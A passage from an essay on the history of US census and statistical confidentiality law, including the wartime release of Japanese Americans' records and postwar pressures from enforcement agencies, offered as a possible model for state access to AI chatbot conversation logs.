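# Statistical Confidentiality Firewalls as a Model for State Access to AI Conversation Logs

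## What is a statistical confidentiality firewall?

A statistical confidentiality firewall is the set of laws and working arrangements that stops officials from using identifiable statistical records for or against the people those records describe. National statistics offices, such as the US Census Bureau, collect names, ages and household details from nearly everyone in a country. Police, tax, immigration and intelligence agencies may read the tables these offices publish, but the law bars them from seeing the completed forms.

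Companies that run AI chatbots hold another large store of personal records in their logs of what users typed and what the system answered. Governments can demand those records, and no statistical law covers them. No known law or campaign applies the statistical model to them, and it is an open question whether something like the census arrangement could govern them.

A census return records each household's answers to the same few questions, including the age of each child. A school board can use counts of children by age to work out how many desks to buy, but an inspector could use one child's age, along with her name and address, to help show that the local mill employs a child. *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2009) reports that the census director, William Mott Steuart, admitted in 1922 that his bureau was "regularly furnishing" children's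 ages to the tax authorities, who were enforcing a tax on businesses that employed child labor.

A stored AI conversation, unlike a form, has no fixed questions. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether cash from weekend roofing jobs counts as taxable income. He uploads a bank statement so the chatbot can add up the deposits, then asks what usually happens to people who never declared such money. The company's servers may now hold his questions, the replies, the statement and the email address on his account. No official asked him for any of this, and a tax investigator would learn more from it than from most forms.

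Statisticians call records about single persons, households or firms, like the girl's line on the form, microdata. A tabulation is a table of counts or averages for a group or an area, with no individual records in it. The school board uses the girl's age for a statistical purpose, because it is describing a group and makes no decisions about her. The inspector's use is an enforcement use, which means using a record to investigate, tax, prosecute, deport or regulate the person or firm it describes.

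### Why statisticians wanted the separation

For centuries, states counted people in order to tax, conscript and police them, and statistics were a by-product. Anderson and Seltzer trace the modern separation of statistics from these activities to the nineteenth century, when statisticians began to argue that the two undermined each other. A factory owner who expects the tax office to read his answers has a reason to distort them, and distorted answers make the totals wrong for everyone.

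Early worries about census confidentiality in the United States were about business information, and more about private snooping than about the state. In 1880 the census superintendent, Francis Amasa Walker, publicly denied a rumor that his office was connected with the Bradstreet Commercial Agency, a credit-reporting firm. Government itself became a threat when Congress created agencies to investigate monopolies and regulate railroads. From 1903 the Census Bureau shared a department with one of these agencies, the Bureau of Corporations, and the department's secretary ordered the census to open its manufacturing returns to that bureau's officials. The census director refused, and the cabinet sided with him. The account of this dispute relies on the recollection of the statistician Walter Willcox, who described it in 1914 and acknowledged that his memory might be wrong.

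The argument for secrecy is mainly practical, with privacy a secondary concern. Officials promised secrecy because they wanted accurate answers, and Congress still reasons that way. One of the findings in its main modern confidentiality law is that declining public trust makes statistics less accurate and complete. This reasoning also limits the promise, because people can reject it if they doubt that secrecy improves the answers or think another use of the records is worth some lost accuracy.

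### The parts of the firewall in American law

Congress created the American firewall mainly through two laws. *Title 13* of the U.S. Code governs the Commerce Department's Census Bureau. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) extends similar protection to data that other federal agencies collect under a pledge of confidentiality and only for statistics. Congress passed CIPSEA in 2002 and re-enacted it in a 2018 law, and it is now in *Title 44* of the U.S. Code (2022).

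Both laws limit the purposes for which data may be used. Section 9 of Title 13 bars the Secretary of Commerce and everyone else in the department from using census answers for anything except the statistical purposes for which people supplied them. That section does not define "statistical purposes", but CIPSEA's definitions help fill the gap. Under CIPSEA, a statistical purpose is the description, estimation or analysis of groups without identifying their members. A nonstatistical purpose is any other use of identifiable data, including one that "affects the rights, privileges, or benefits of a particular identifiable respondent". Congress listed administrative, regulatory, law enforcement and adjudicatory uses as examples.

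The limit on purpose matters even when no record leaves the department that collected it. The Department of Commerce, for example, runs the census and also enforces export controls. Without the limit, it could search census files for companies to inspect.

A separate rule allows only sworn officers and employees of the department to examine individual census reports. Section 9 has a short list of gateways, which are written exceptions for named purposes, but no general exception for police, immigration officers or spies. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, listed the gateways in *Census Confidentiality and the PATRIOT Act* (2010). A person may obtain a copy of his or her own return. Local governments may check certain address information, two other statistical agencies may receive certain business data, and the Department of Agriculture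 may receive data for the farm census. There was also a gateway for a board that monitored the census. A few provisions outside Title 13 deal with particular cases, such as the release of old returns through the National Archives after 72 years.

CIPSEA permits more disclosure. An agency may release identifiable data for a nonstatistical use if the respondent gives informed consent, the head of the agency approves and no other law forbids it. It may also give data to prosecutors pursuing people who submitted false statistical information. Congress added that nothing in CIPSEA authorizes the release of the Census Bureau's protected data for nonstatistical purposes, so the Bureau's stricter rule still applies. Congress also classed Freedom of Information Act releases of data collected under a confidentiality pledge as a nonstatistical use, which keeps journalists and business rivals from obtaining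 the data that way.

Without a bar on disclosure, every useful file would draw requests, many of them reasonable. Section 8 of Title 13 meets part of that demand by letting the Secretary prepare special tabulations for other agencies, for a fee, as long as they do not reveal what any particular respondent reported. No one may use what the bureau supplies under that section to the detriment of a respondent or another person to whom the information relates, except to prosecute violations of Title 13.

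### Subpoenas and the statute's strongest words

A ban on voluntary sharing does not settle whether a prosecutor can obtain records with a court order. Immunity from legal process means that nobody can obtain a record by subpoena, warrant or court order, or use it as evidence. In Section 9, the phrase "immune from legal process" covers only the copies of census reports that respondents keep, a protection Congress added in 1962. Descriptions of the law are often unclear about this limit. The Congressional Research Service, for example, describes the bar on evidence as covering census reports collected from individuals and establishments, without restricting it to retained copies.

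Protection for the bureau's own files depends instead on how courts read the general ban on disclosure, and so far they have read it strictly. The Office of Legal Counsel quotes the Supreme Court's 1982 decision in *Baldrige v. Shapiro*, which found in sections 8 and 9 an "explicit congressional intent to preclude all disclosure of raw census data". Federal appeals courts have described a "rigid immunity" from publication and from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side can demand the other's documents. CIPSEA's central section also does not mention subpoenas, so its protection against them has to come from the ban on nonstatistical disclosure and from the definition that counts law enforcement and adjudication as nonstatistical.

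A promise of confidentiality may not protect records from a subpoena if no statute backs it. *Special Problems of Statistical-Reporting and Research Systems*, a chapter of a 1973 federal report on computerized records, describes a private research firm in Princeton, New Jersey, that was running a federally funded experiment with income payments to poor families. The firm's subcontract provided that the families' financial information would remain strictly confidential. In 1969 the county prosecutor, who suspected welfare fraud, subpoenaed the payment histories of 14 families. The firm found that it had no legal basis for resisting, because the contract bound only the firm and its funder.

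### People, custody and tables

Insiders who leak face criminal penalties. Section 214, reproduced on the Census Bureau's *Title 13* page, sets a maximum of a $5,000 fine, five years in prison, or both. Congress raised both penalties in 1976, when the maximum fine was $1,000. General federal sentencing law now allows higher fines for felonies, so the current maximum is five years in prison, a $250,000 fine, or both, according to the Census Bureau's *Federal Law* page. CIPSEA carries the same maximum, but only for someone who discloses willfully and knows that the law forbids it.

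Both penalties apply to the person who hands over the data, but neither provision names the official who asks for the data or uses them afterward. An agency that wants the records therefore runs much less legal risk than the clerk who supplies them, which is a weakness if the pressure to disclose comes from the clerk's superiors.

The penalties apply to people who have taken an oath or agreed to the same limits, so the promise of confidentiality binds the individuals who can open the files as well as the institution. Census staff sign an affidavit of nondisclosure when they are hired, and the Census Bureau's *Oath of Non-Disclosure* describes the duty as lifelong. Outside researchers can work with some restricted data if they have an approved project and obtain special sworn status, which requires a background investigation and fingerprinting. CIPSEA similarly lets an agency appoint contractors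 and academics as "agents", who must agree in writing to obey the confidentiality laws.

Separate custody means that a unit whose main job is statistics holds the records, apart from the offices that make decisions about individuals. Under CIPSEA, the Office of Management and Budget designates these units, and each must use people's responses only for statistics. The Census Bureau and the two agencies with which it may share business data, the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Bureau of Labor Statistics, must also train staff, secure the data physically and electronically, and record who looked at confidential data and for which project. The access record makes it possible to trace misuse that would otherwise be hard to tell from ordinary work.

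Custody of confidential records is hardest to maintain when the request serves a good purpose. *Personal Privacy in an Information Society* (1977), the report of the Privacy Protection Study Commission, which Congress had set up to study personal records, describes such a case. Officials in the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare wanted identifiable records on family planning procedures from the National Center for Health Statistics, part of the same department, to check whether consent procedures for sterilization were adequate. This was plainly in the patients' interest. The center refused, citing its own statute. The department's secretary had discretion to overrule it and did not, although the Commission thought he might well have done so if the legislative history had been less clear.

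Organizationally, the separation is only partial. The Census Bureau answers to the Secretary of Commerce, a member of the President's cabinet, and Title 13 gives most of its powers to the Secretary by name. Section 9 restrains the Secretary and everyone below that office.

The last part concerns what the office publishes, because a table with no names in it can still identify someone. The Commission's example was a study of people in an unusual occupation, such as network television anchorwomen, where age or income may point to one person. Section 9 forbids any publication from which a reader could identify the data of a particular person or establishment. CIPSEA defines identifiable data just as broadly, to include anything that lets someone reasonably infer an identity "by either direct or indirect means".

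Statisticians meet these rules with disclosure avoidance, which includes merging small categories, withholding risky figures and adding small random errors. The Census Bureau also has a Disclosure Review Board, which the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* lists among the bureau's internal controls. The work has become harder as computers and outside databases improve. *"Differential Privacy" in the U.S. Census* (2025), a briefing from the Leadership Conference Education Fund, a civil rights organization, warns that analysts could now reconstruct the underlying answers from supposedly anonymous tables. The bureau adopted differential privacy, a mathematical method of adding noise, for the 2020 census. If disclosure avoidance failed, the rest of the firewall would matter much less, because anyone could work out confidential answers from public tables without a subpoena.

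### The general principle

The American statutes are one version of a wider professional rule. The United Nations Statistics Division's *The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* sets out ten principles. The sixth requires that individual data that statistical agencies collect to compile statistics, whether about people or legal entities such as companies, be "strictly confidential and used exclusively for statistical purposes". The Conference of European Statisticians adopted the principles in 1991, the UN Statistical Commission followed in 1994, and the General Assembly endorsed them in 2014. Principle 6 has no gateways, which makes it stricter on paper than Title 13. But it also has no penalties, and a General Assembly resolution of this kind does not bind courts or police forces, so each country has to enforce the principle through its own law.

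The Privacy Protection Study Commission gave the most careful account of the idea behind such rules, which it called functional separation. This means keeping the use of information about a person for research or statistics separate from its use in making a decision about that person. The Commission was more concerned with separating functions than with separating buildings. To classify a doubtful activity, it asked whether the people doing it would gain anything from knowing who the individuals were. Names add nothing to a study of good management practice, so it can count as research. If an inquiry needs names, its organizers cannot honestly promise respondents confidentiality.

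Functional separation lets identifiable records flow in only one direction. Tax and benefit offices may send them to statisticians who show a need and accept strict safeguards, but records collected for statistics may return to decision-makers only as totals or in anonymous form. CIPSEA now works in a similar way. Federal agencies must, as far as practicable, give statistical agencies the data they request for developing evidence, unless another statute prohibits it, and the ban on nonstatistical use stops the data from flowing back. This one-way rule also creates risk, because the more administrative files a statistical office receives, the more information it holds about each person and the greater the damage if the limits on outgoing data fail.

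The Commission did not think the barrier could be absolute. It proposed exceptions for audits that Congress had authorized, for transfers to the National Archives, and for court orders in investigations of the researchers themselves. In the last case, nobody could use the records as evidence against the people in the study. It would also have let researchers disclose what was needed to prevent continuing or imminent physical injury. Section 9 of Title 13 has no emergency exception.

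The Commission went further on remedies than Congress later did in CIPSEA's penalty section. It wanted individuals to have a right to sue over an improper disclosure, against both the agency that released the data and the agency that sought them. It rejected a privilege belonging to the researcher because it thought the protection should serve the person the records describe and leave the record-keeper accountable.

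### What a conversation log contains

A conversation log is the stored record of a person's use of an AI system, including their prompts, the system's answers, any uploaded files, and account data. Investigators and companies commonly divide it into content, which covers the prompts, answers and files, and non-content data, such as the user's name, email address and payment information. Police can use non-content data to identify an account holder, and content to learn what that person was worried about on a particular night.

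A census return hardly has this division, since name, address and answers are on the same form and section 9 protects all the information a respondent provides. In a conversation log the division is less clear than it looks, because people identify themselves as they write. They mention an employer, a child's school or a diagnosis, and they paste in letters with their address at the top. Even with the account name deleted, the log may be as easy to trace as the anchorwoman's questionnaire.

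Census responses and chat logs are also created differently. The government asks census questions, which people often have a legal duty to answer, and the public benefits from the answers. A chatbot user volunteers information to a private company and gets something back immediately. The company keeps the log for its own purposes, which may include running and improving the service and watching for abuse, and some of those uses involve decisions about an identified user. AI companies have no counterpart to section 9, and a confidentiality promise in their terms of service looks more like the Princeton firm's contract than like a statute.

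Copying the census model would therefore take more than changing the name of the record-holder in Title 13. It is worth attempting only if the original worked, and wars, tax investigations, antitrust cases and terrorism inquiries have tested that model since 1910. The remaining questions are how well the separation held when officials had strong reasons to break it, and whether lawmakers could build a similar one around people's conversations with AI systems.

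## Did the American census keep its promise up to 1947?

The census director won his dispute with the Bureau of Corporations by appealing to a pledge of secrecy, which a less sympathetic cabinet could have ignored. Congress wrote secrecy into law for the 1910 census. Section 25 of the 1909 Census Act, as Anderson and Seltzer quote it, let the Census Bureau use the answers of an "establishment of productive industry" only for the statistical purposes for which the owner had supplied them. Only sworn census employees could look at an individual report, and the bureau could publish nothing that identified a particular firm.

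Congress gave households no such protection, because Americans had long treated population returns as nearly a public record. Up to 1840, the marshals who took the census had to post the returns in two public places in each district so that neighbors could correct mistakes. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Confidentiality and Privacy*, the first promise of confidentiality came in 1840 and concerned business questions. From 1890, local officials could buy lists of residents, with age, sex, birthplace and race, for 25 cents per hundred names. *It's None of Their Damn Business* (Ruggles and Magnuson, 2023) points out that the 1909 Act went further and let the census director release population data at his discretion, for genealogical or other purposes.

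President William Howard Taft made the public a much broader promise in his proclamation of March 15, 1910, the first that a president had issued about a census. He said that the count had nothing to do with taxation, army or jury service, school attendance, immigration or the enforcement of any law, and that no person could "be harmed in any way" by answering. He also mentioned the heavy penalty for employees who disclosed what they learned. They did face up to two years in prison, but the penalty did not stop the director from authorizing a release himself.

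### Draft evaders, deportations and the child labor tax

After the United States entered the First World War in 1917, age determined who had to register for the draft, and the 1910 census had recorded everyone's age. A legal opinion of June 26, 1917, which the U.S. Census Bureau attributes to the Solicitor General, allowed the census director to give draft officials names and ages because it did not appear that this would harm anyone. The bureau then sent transcripts to the Justice Department and local draft boards, often about men already arrested for evading the draft. It also sent some to men who were unsure of their own age, and both sides used transcripts in court.

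The director, Samuel L. Rogers, believed that "every branch of Government, including this Bureau ..." in getting men registered, Ruggles and Magnuson report. *The Myth of Census Confidentiality*, Okamura's statement to the federal commission that investigated the wartime internment of Japanese Americans, cites a later director's account that the bureau released the records of several hundred young men in 1918 for prosecutions. The 1909 law did not protect population returns, and officials in Woodrow Wilson's administration argued that Taft's proclamation did not have the force of law. The bureau therefore did not need a special war powers act, which Okamura assumed had made the release possible.

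In 1920, while enumerators were still at work, the Justice Department asked census officials in Toledo, Ohio, for information about people's citizenship to use in deportation cases. The government's lawyers again left the decision to the director, and advised that he could consider whether the request would interfere with the count. They read the new 1920 Census Act as protecting only private businesses. A year later, the bureau's clerks compiled the names and addresses of illiterate people for states and organizations running literacy campaigns.

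By 1922 the tax authorities were receiving children's ages for the child labor tax, though the census director, William Mott Steuart, disliked the arrangement. A factory could therefore be harmed by other people's census answers, even though the law protected its own return. Taft had told the public that the census had nothing to do with military service, immigration or taxation, and the 1920 proclamation repeated his words. Within twelve years of his proclamation, officials had used census records, or tried to use them, for all three. None of this broke a statute, but the proclamations had misled people who believed them.

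Protection in these years depended heavily on who held the files. Ethelbert Stewart, who ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics from 1920 to 1932, reportedly refused to give a congressional committee figures on individual car manufacturers. When the chairman threatened a subpoena, Stewart is supposed to have replied, "You do, and I'll burn them first." The story comes secondhand from a colleague who held a senior post at the bureau in the late 1940s.

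### The 1929 Act and the women of Rochester

With the support of census officials, Congress extended the protection to individuals in the 1929 Census Act. Section 11 restricted the use of everyone's answers to statistical purposes and allowed only sworn employees to examine them. Congress also provided that "in no case" could anyone use the information to the detriment of the person it described. However, governors and courts could still obtain certain individual records until 1976.

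The following year, the Women's Bureau in the Department of Labor asked for the names, addresses, occupations and employment status of women living in Rochester, New York. The Census Bureau referred the request to Attorney General William D. Mitchell, who decided on September 29, 1930, that the new law did not allow the release, even though the request had a benevolent purpose.

That made it easier to refuse the police. Afterward, the bureau routinely turned down requests from law enforcement and security agencies, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. One was to identify foreign-born people in a Washington neighborhood where the government was considering an official residence. Others were to check addresses that suspects in drug or immigration cases had given as alibis.

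Evidence from the FBI supports the Census Bureau's claim that it protected its records, which would otherwise deserve some suspicion. *Discussion*, Anderson and Seltzer's 2006 journal reply to another statistician, cites an April 1940 memo in which FBI director J. Edgar Hoover complained of numerous absolute refusals when his agents asked about people under investigation. One case involved a Japanese American. Hoover wanted the law changed, which gave him a reason to stress the refusals, but he would have had little need for a new law if his agents had been getting the records anyway.

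### How the administration removed the protection

In late 1939, with war under way in Europe, the Justice Department and military intelligence drafted an amendment to the census law. It would have opened individual returns to the FBI and to army and navy intelligence for espionage cases and "other matters relating to the national defense". The Attorney General or either military secretary would only have had to decide that access served the public welfare.

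The census director, William Lane Austin, led the opposition, with help from Stuart Rice, who headed the Division of Statistical Standards, the Bureau of the Budget office that coordinated federal statistics. The 1940 census was months away, and opponents argued that the change would discourage people from answering and be unwise in an election year. President Franklin Roosevelt agreed in early 1940 not to send the bill to Congress, so Americans filled in their 1940 forms under the full protection of the 1929 Act.

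Roosevelt won reelection that November, and in early 1941 his administration forced Austin to retire. Austin's successor, J. C. Capt, had worked in the Works Progress Administration, a New Deal jobs agency, and then handled patronage appointments for the census. Within days of taking over, Capt revived the effort that Austin had blocked. His version was milder than the FBI's because it required the President to approve rules for using the returns, and anyone who broke those rules would face a fine or up to six months in prison. The Senate passed it in August 1941, but it stalled in a suspicious House committee.

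Four days after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, Capt reminded the Secretary of Commerce, Jesse Jones, that the confidentiality law still applied, and proposed an executive order to get around it, but the attempt failed. The director of the Bureau of the Budget then refused to put a repeal of the law into the administration's draft of the Second War Powers bill, a large package of emergency powers. Capt got the repeal in through the House instead. On February 4, 1942, Jones sent the proposal to the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, and the committee quickly adopted it as an amendment.

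Congress did this openly. *The New York Times* reported within days that the committee had voted to withdraw the 1940 promise, and that some agencies wanted information about Japanese residents, including those who had avoided evacuation orders on the coast. At a hearing in March, a senator from Vermont said that the army could compare its list of evacuees with the census to see whom it had missed. The bill became law on March 27, 1942.

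Capt was willing to help the defense authorities identify individuals even before the law changed. At a January meeting of the bureau's advisory committee, he acknowledged that the law required him to keep individual information confidential, but said that if the authorities wanted the names of missing Japanese Americans, "I would give them further means of checking individuals." On March 21, six days before the bill became law, he telegraphed Calvert Dedrick, a census statistician then working with the army on the West Coast, telling him to act "without being hampered by old Bureau habits, precedents, and practices" that did not suit the emergency. Anderson and Seltzer admit that their own early work blamed Dedrick too much for a policy that was Capt's.

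The amendment became section 1402. It allowed the Secretary of Commerce to give any agency any record the department held, regardless of other laws, for use "in connection with the conduct of the war". The head of the agency had to ask in writing, but no judge had to approve the request, and the agency did not have to suspect the people whose records it wanted. The section covered records "now or hereafter" in the department's possession, which included answers people had given in 1940 under a promise of secrecy.

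Executive Order 9157, which Roosevelt issued on May 9, 1942, set out how agencies should make requests and pay for the work. If an agency wanted information "of a statistical character", it had to send a copy of its request to Rice's division, and the Secretary of Commerce had to report his decision. The order therefore gave Rice no right to hear about requests aimed at particular people, which threatened confidentiality most. Later in 1942 Congress passed the Federal Reports Act, a broader law on sharing data between agencies, whose main effects on confidentiality came after the war.

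### What the agencies asked for

Letters between departments had to pass through the office of the Commerce Department's chief clerk. Anderson and Seltzer searched that office's files and found nine episodes involving business records.

| Requesting agency | When | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| War Production Board | August 1942 | Confidential industrial and economic information |
| Department of Agriculture (food distribution) | February 1943 | Mailing lists |
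| Office of Price Administration | February 1943 | Mailing lists from the 1939 retail census |
| Treasury Department | February to March 1943 | Mailing lists of shops |
| Defense Plants Corporation | April 1944 | Output of certain chemicals, plant by plant |
| Tennessee Valley Authority | March 1945 | Information on superphosphate production |
| Department of Agriculture (economics) | April 1945 | Lists of large farms and names and addresses of farm operators |
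| Department of Labor | August 1945 | List of all manufacturing establishments in 1939 |
| Civilian Production Administration | November 1945 | Confidential data from the 1939 Census of Manufactures |

Much of this sharing looks mild. Five of the nine requests were for lists of names and addresses, and the Treasury wanted its list so it could send shops posters advertising war bonds. Businesses generally seem to have accepted the sharing as part of the war effort. But the researchers could identify a specific purpose for only two of the nine requests, and they did not trace what the receiving agencies did with the records.

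The letters do show how quickly the safeguards became a formality. When an official of the Treasury's savings campaign asked for the shop lists in February 1943, the Commerce Department told him that the order required a letter from the Treasury Secretary himself, but that staff were already preparing and forwarding the lists to avoid delay. The Secretary's letter arrived almost three weeks later.

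The Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power and fertilizer producer, was the only agency that did not get what it asked for. A business association had collected much of the data it wanted on superphosphate, a fertilizer. The Commerce Department was willing to release the figures the census had gathered, but hesitated to release the association's because it expected "severe criticism from the Industry". The authority withdrew its request. In this case, fear of industry criticism protected the records more than the census pledge did.

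The nine episodes are a minimum, and the real number was probably far higher. On August 14, 1942, Rice wrote to three agencies that had failed to send him copies of their requests for confidential information. He listed 26 requests from the War Production Board, four from the Office of Price Administration and one from the Tariff Commission. Agencies had made at least 31 requests in the first 96 days of the executive order, or about one every three days. At that rate, the total would have reached about 600 by the time the section expired.

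That projection is rough, since demand may well have been heaviest while the war economy was getting organized, and Rice counted requests without recording which ones the department granted. Still, none of his 31 can be among the nine in the chief clerk's files, because the earliest of those nine is a letter from the War Production Board dated August 17, three days after Rice's complaint. That letter may have been an attempt to formalize an existing arrangement.

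Records of the transfers are sparse for several reasons. The chief clerk's files appear incomplete, and Anderson and Seltzer found no matching copies in the Census Bureau's archived records. Once the transfers became routine, agencies often contacted census officials directly, bypassing the Commerce Department. Rice's right to be informed seems to have had little effect. The researchers found one report to him from the Commerce Department, about the chemical plants in 1944, and none in the archives of his own division. An auditor relying on the official reports would have concluded that almost no transfers had taken place.

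### The Washington list

In the most serious known case, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau Jr. asked the Commerce Department on August 4, 1943, for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area. The Secret Service, which guards the president, was then part of the Treasury. The Census Bureau supplied the information seven days later, and the memos carry Capt's initials, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*, a 2007 Scientific American report on Anderson and Seltzer's discovery.

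The Los Angeles Times' *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans' data* reported at the time of the discovery that the list had 79 names. The list also gave addresses, ages, sex, citizenship status and occupations, according to the Honolulu Advertiser. The bureau had given a small file of microdata, selected by ancestry, to an agency that investigated individuals.

The stated reason was a threat to Roosevelt. In March 1942 Juichi Uyemoto, traveling by train to the Manzanar internment camp in California, had reportedly told another passenger that they ought to have the "guts" to kill the president. By the time Morgenthau wrote, 17 months had passed, and Uyemoto had been in a mental hospital with schizophrenia. Seltzer concluded that he posed no imminent threat. Even if he had, his remark in California was a poor reason to single out 79 people on the other side of the country whose only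 known connection with him was ancestry. As of 2007, the researchers had not established whether the Secret Service put any of them under surveillance.

Seltzer thought the seven-day reply suggested "a well-established path" between the agencies and earlier disclosures of the same kind. Speed alone is weak evidence for that, because the list was short and the bureau already had a separate set of punched cards for Japanese Americans. The researchers also found references to five later requests from law enforcement or surveillance agencies, including the FBI, but none concerned Japanese Americans. Fordham University, where Seltzer worked, reported that the bureau had given the FBI information about other people counted in 1940.

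The records that Anderson and Seltzer found do not show that the bureau handed over names of Japanese Americans anywhere else. On the West Coast, where the army forcibly removed more than 100,000 people, the only help the bureau is proven to have given was tabulations without names. In 2006 the two researchers still considered it an open question whether the bureau had shared individual records, and they had published evidence for both answers.

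### Why none of it was illegal

Capt and his superiors broke no confidentiality law when they sent the 79 names, because 16 months earlier Congress had overridden the 1929 Act for any request that qualified as war business. The Act's ban on using answers to anyone's detriment and its penalties for employees remained in force for other requests. Under Section 1402, the agency that wanted the records and the Commerce Department decided what qualified.

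From the autumn of 1939 to the spring of 1942, the protection kept census records from agencies that badly wanted them, and the administration could get past it only by asking Congress for a public vote. But the administration could replace both the director and the statute, and it replaced the director first. Austin had defended the law as director, but his successor, Capt, used the position to have it set aside. This gave members of Congress less reason to think that the change would damage the census.

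Criminal penalties do not apply to a director who persuades Congress to change the rules. Okamura argued that even if the law stayed the same, it would not restrain senior officials if the Attorney General declined to prosecute them. Since nobody could prevent another war powers act, he proposed giving the federal courts custody of identifiable census records, which they would seal for a fixed period. Congress could repeal that arrangement too, but until it did, an agency seeking the records would have to deal with the courts, and a president cannot give orders to a court as he can to the Commerce Department.

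Okamura gave Section 1402's expiry date as the end of 1944, but the Commerce Department was still granting requests under it in November 1945, which supports Anderson and Seltzer's date of March 1947. The 1929 rules then applied again. By then, other agencies had held copies of confidential returns for up to five years.

### Six decades of denial

According to Okamura, the bureau used the internment as evidence that it could keep a secret, for the 1960 census and those that followed. In a 1980 script for television appearances, the bureau said that the Secretary of War had asked for the names, addresses and ages of all Japanese Americans on the coast, and that it had refused. It called this an example of "Bureau steadfastness". The script also put the number of people interned at several hundred.

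Okamura and other critics challenged this account. In December 1980 the census director, Vincent Barabba, conceded that "a different account would be appropriate in the future", but added that the bureau had no evidence of any release of identifiable information while section 1402 was in force. Yet a bureau publication of May 1988 again stated that the War Department could not obtain names and addresses from the 1940 census because the law forbade it.

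In March 2000, after Anderson and Seltzer had published research on the tabulations, the bureau's director, Kenneth Prewitt, apologized for its part in the internment. He acknowledged that the bureau had obscured its role for years, and that some of its documents gave the false impression that it had protected Japanese Americans. He asked people to presume that it had not disclosed individual records until someone proved otherwise. The Washington list proved otherwise seven years later. Prewitt, who had left office by then, called the evidence convincing. A bureau spokeswoman stressed that the wartime disclosures had been legal and that privacy protections had become far stronger.

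By then the claim had spread well beyond the bureau's publicity. In *Coming To Our Census*, Sullivan (2020) recalls teaching her students that the bureau had refused to reveal individual information during the war, even under considerable pressure. She was a specialist who had studied under Philip Hauser, a senior census official and later acting director.

Historians and officials still disagree about whether anyone set out to deceive. Anderson and Seltzer wrote that people had forgotten, deliberately hidden, obscured or otherwise lost the evidence of various disclosures. In *Comment on Article by Anderson and Seltzer* (2009), Louis Kincannon, who directed the bureau from 2002 to 2008, objected that they had mistaken poor filing for conspiracy. As proof that nobody had hidden the evidence, he cited two December 1942 documents from Hauser's office files in the National Archives. They listed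 the bureau's war work that year, including disclosures of microdata about people and businesses.

This is a reasonable defense against the charge of a cover-up, but it makes the denials look more careless. Evidence against them was in the bureau's archived records, and neither Barabba in 1980 nor the staff who prepared the 1988 publication appear to have found it. That evidence also means the bureau had begun releasing personal records by the end of 1942, months before Morgenthau's request. The bureau now acknowledges that it did not always keep answers confidential, but Anderson (2022), in *The Missing History of the Disclosure of Individual Responses*, finds that it still does not adequately explain its earlier practice or when that practice changed.

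## How did investigators reach statistical records in peacetime, 1947 to 1991?

Agencies that had grown used to census records during the war kept asking for them after section 1402 lapsed in March 1947. Late that year the Federal Munitions Board wanted confidential returns from the census of manufactures. After months of letters between departments, officials agreed that the Census Bureau would release a return only if the firm that had filed it consented. In July 1948 the bureau proposed giving the same answer to the tax authorities, who were asking about the Zigler Canning Company. Anderson and Seltzer report that the new Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, hesitated before signing the letter because he wondered whether it was "good government practice" to keep information from another department.

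Investigators seldom want to ask a suspect's permission, so over the next four decades they looked for ways around the promise.

### The loophole in the Federal Reports Act

Congress had passed the Federal Reports Act in December 1942, partly to spare businesses from answering the same questions for several agencies. Harold Smith, director of the Bureau of the Budget, complained that when one agency refused to share confidential information, another had to collect it again. The Act let him order agencies to share. Employees who received confidential data under the Act faced the same penalties for leaking it as the staff who had collected it.

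Section 4(b) set the limits. An agency could pass on what people had told it only if at least one of four conditions held:

- it released only totals or summaries;
- nobody in authority had declared the information confidential when the agency collected it;
- the people who supplied the information consented;
- the receiving agency had legal authority to collect the information itself, with criminal penalties for anyone who failed to supply it.

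Statisticians thought the last condition covered two statistical agencies that could both survey the same firms. Lawyers at the Justice Department's antitrust division and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which investigates monopolies and unfair competition, read it much more broadly. They could subpoena a company's papers, and the courts could punish a company that ignored the subpoena. They considered this authority to collect information, backed by criminal penalties. If they were right, they could get a firm's confidential answers to a statistical survey whenever they could have subpoenaed the firm.

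Clem Linnenberg, an official in the budget bureau's statistical division, saw a flaw in this argument in April 1945, when the Justice Department was asking the War Production Board and the Bureau of Mines for figures on individual oil companies. The department could not compel anyone to produce papers, he wrote. It could only recommend that a grand jury, an arm of the court, request a subpoena. But Linnenberg also found nothing in the Act that let his office forbid the Bureau of Mines to hand over the figures, or tell the Justice Department to stop "pestering" it. His office could try persuasion, or it could threaten to withhold approval of the Bureau of Mines' future questionnaires, though he doubted that the threat would do much. Two sets of officials read the Act's exception differently, and Congress had not clearly given anyone the job of choosing between their readings.

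### The Bureau of Mines gives way

The argument reached a crisis over oil. After Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956, American companies, with the government's help, redirected crude oil to western Europe. American gasoline prices rose sharply in January 1957. At a Senate hearing, Estes Kefauver asked an assistant secretary of the interior whether he would act if the price went up by fifty cents a gallon, and the official said he had no authority to. The Interior Department badly needed to look more helpful, and on February 14 its secretary, Fred Seaton, promised Congress he would cooperate with the antitrust investigation of the oil industry. Five days later Attorney General Herbert Brownell asked to inspect and copy all the department's petroleum files, including those of the Bureau of Mines.

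The Bureau of Mines gathered its statistics through voluntary questionnaires, which asked whether the bureau could disclose the company's individual data. If the company ticked "no", the department promised to keep the data confidential, "except that they may be disclosed to defense agencies". The antitrust division was not a defense agency, so Brownell could not use this exception. But the bureau could rely only on its own administrative practice, because it had no law like Title 13.

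The bureau's director, Marling Ankeny, warned in March that companies would stop cooperating if they concluded that the promise did not apply to the Justice Department. His superiors backed him and refused the request. In August, Brownell proposed an apparent compromise: his staff would read everything and select what they wanted, and the two departments would then discuss whether it was appropriate to use it. Ankeny objected as strongly as before, but this time the department overruled him. Brownell was President Eisenhower's main adviser on domestic policy and had run his 1952 election campaign. On September 5, 1957, the acting secretary told him that the department would "be guided by your opinion" and opened the files.

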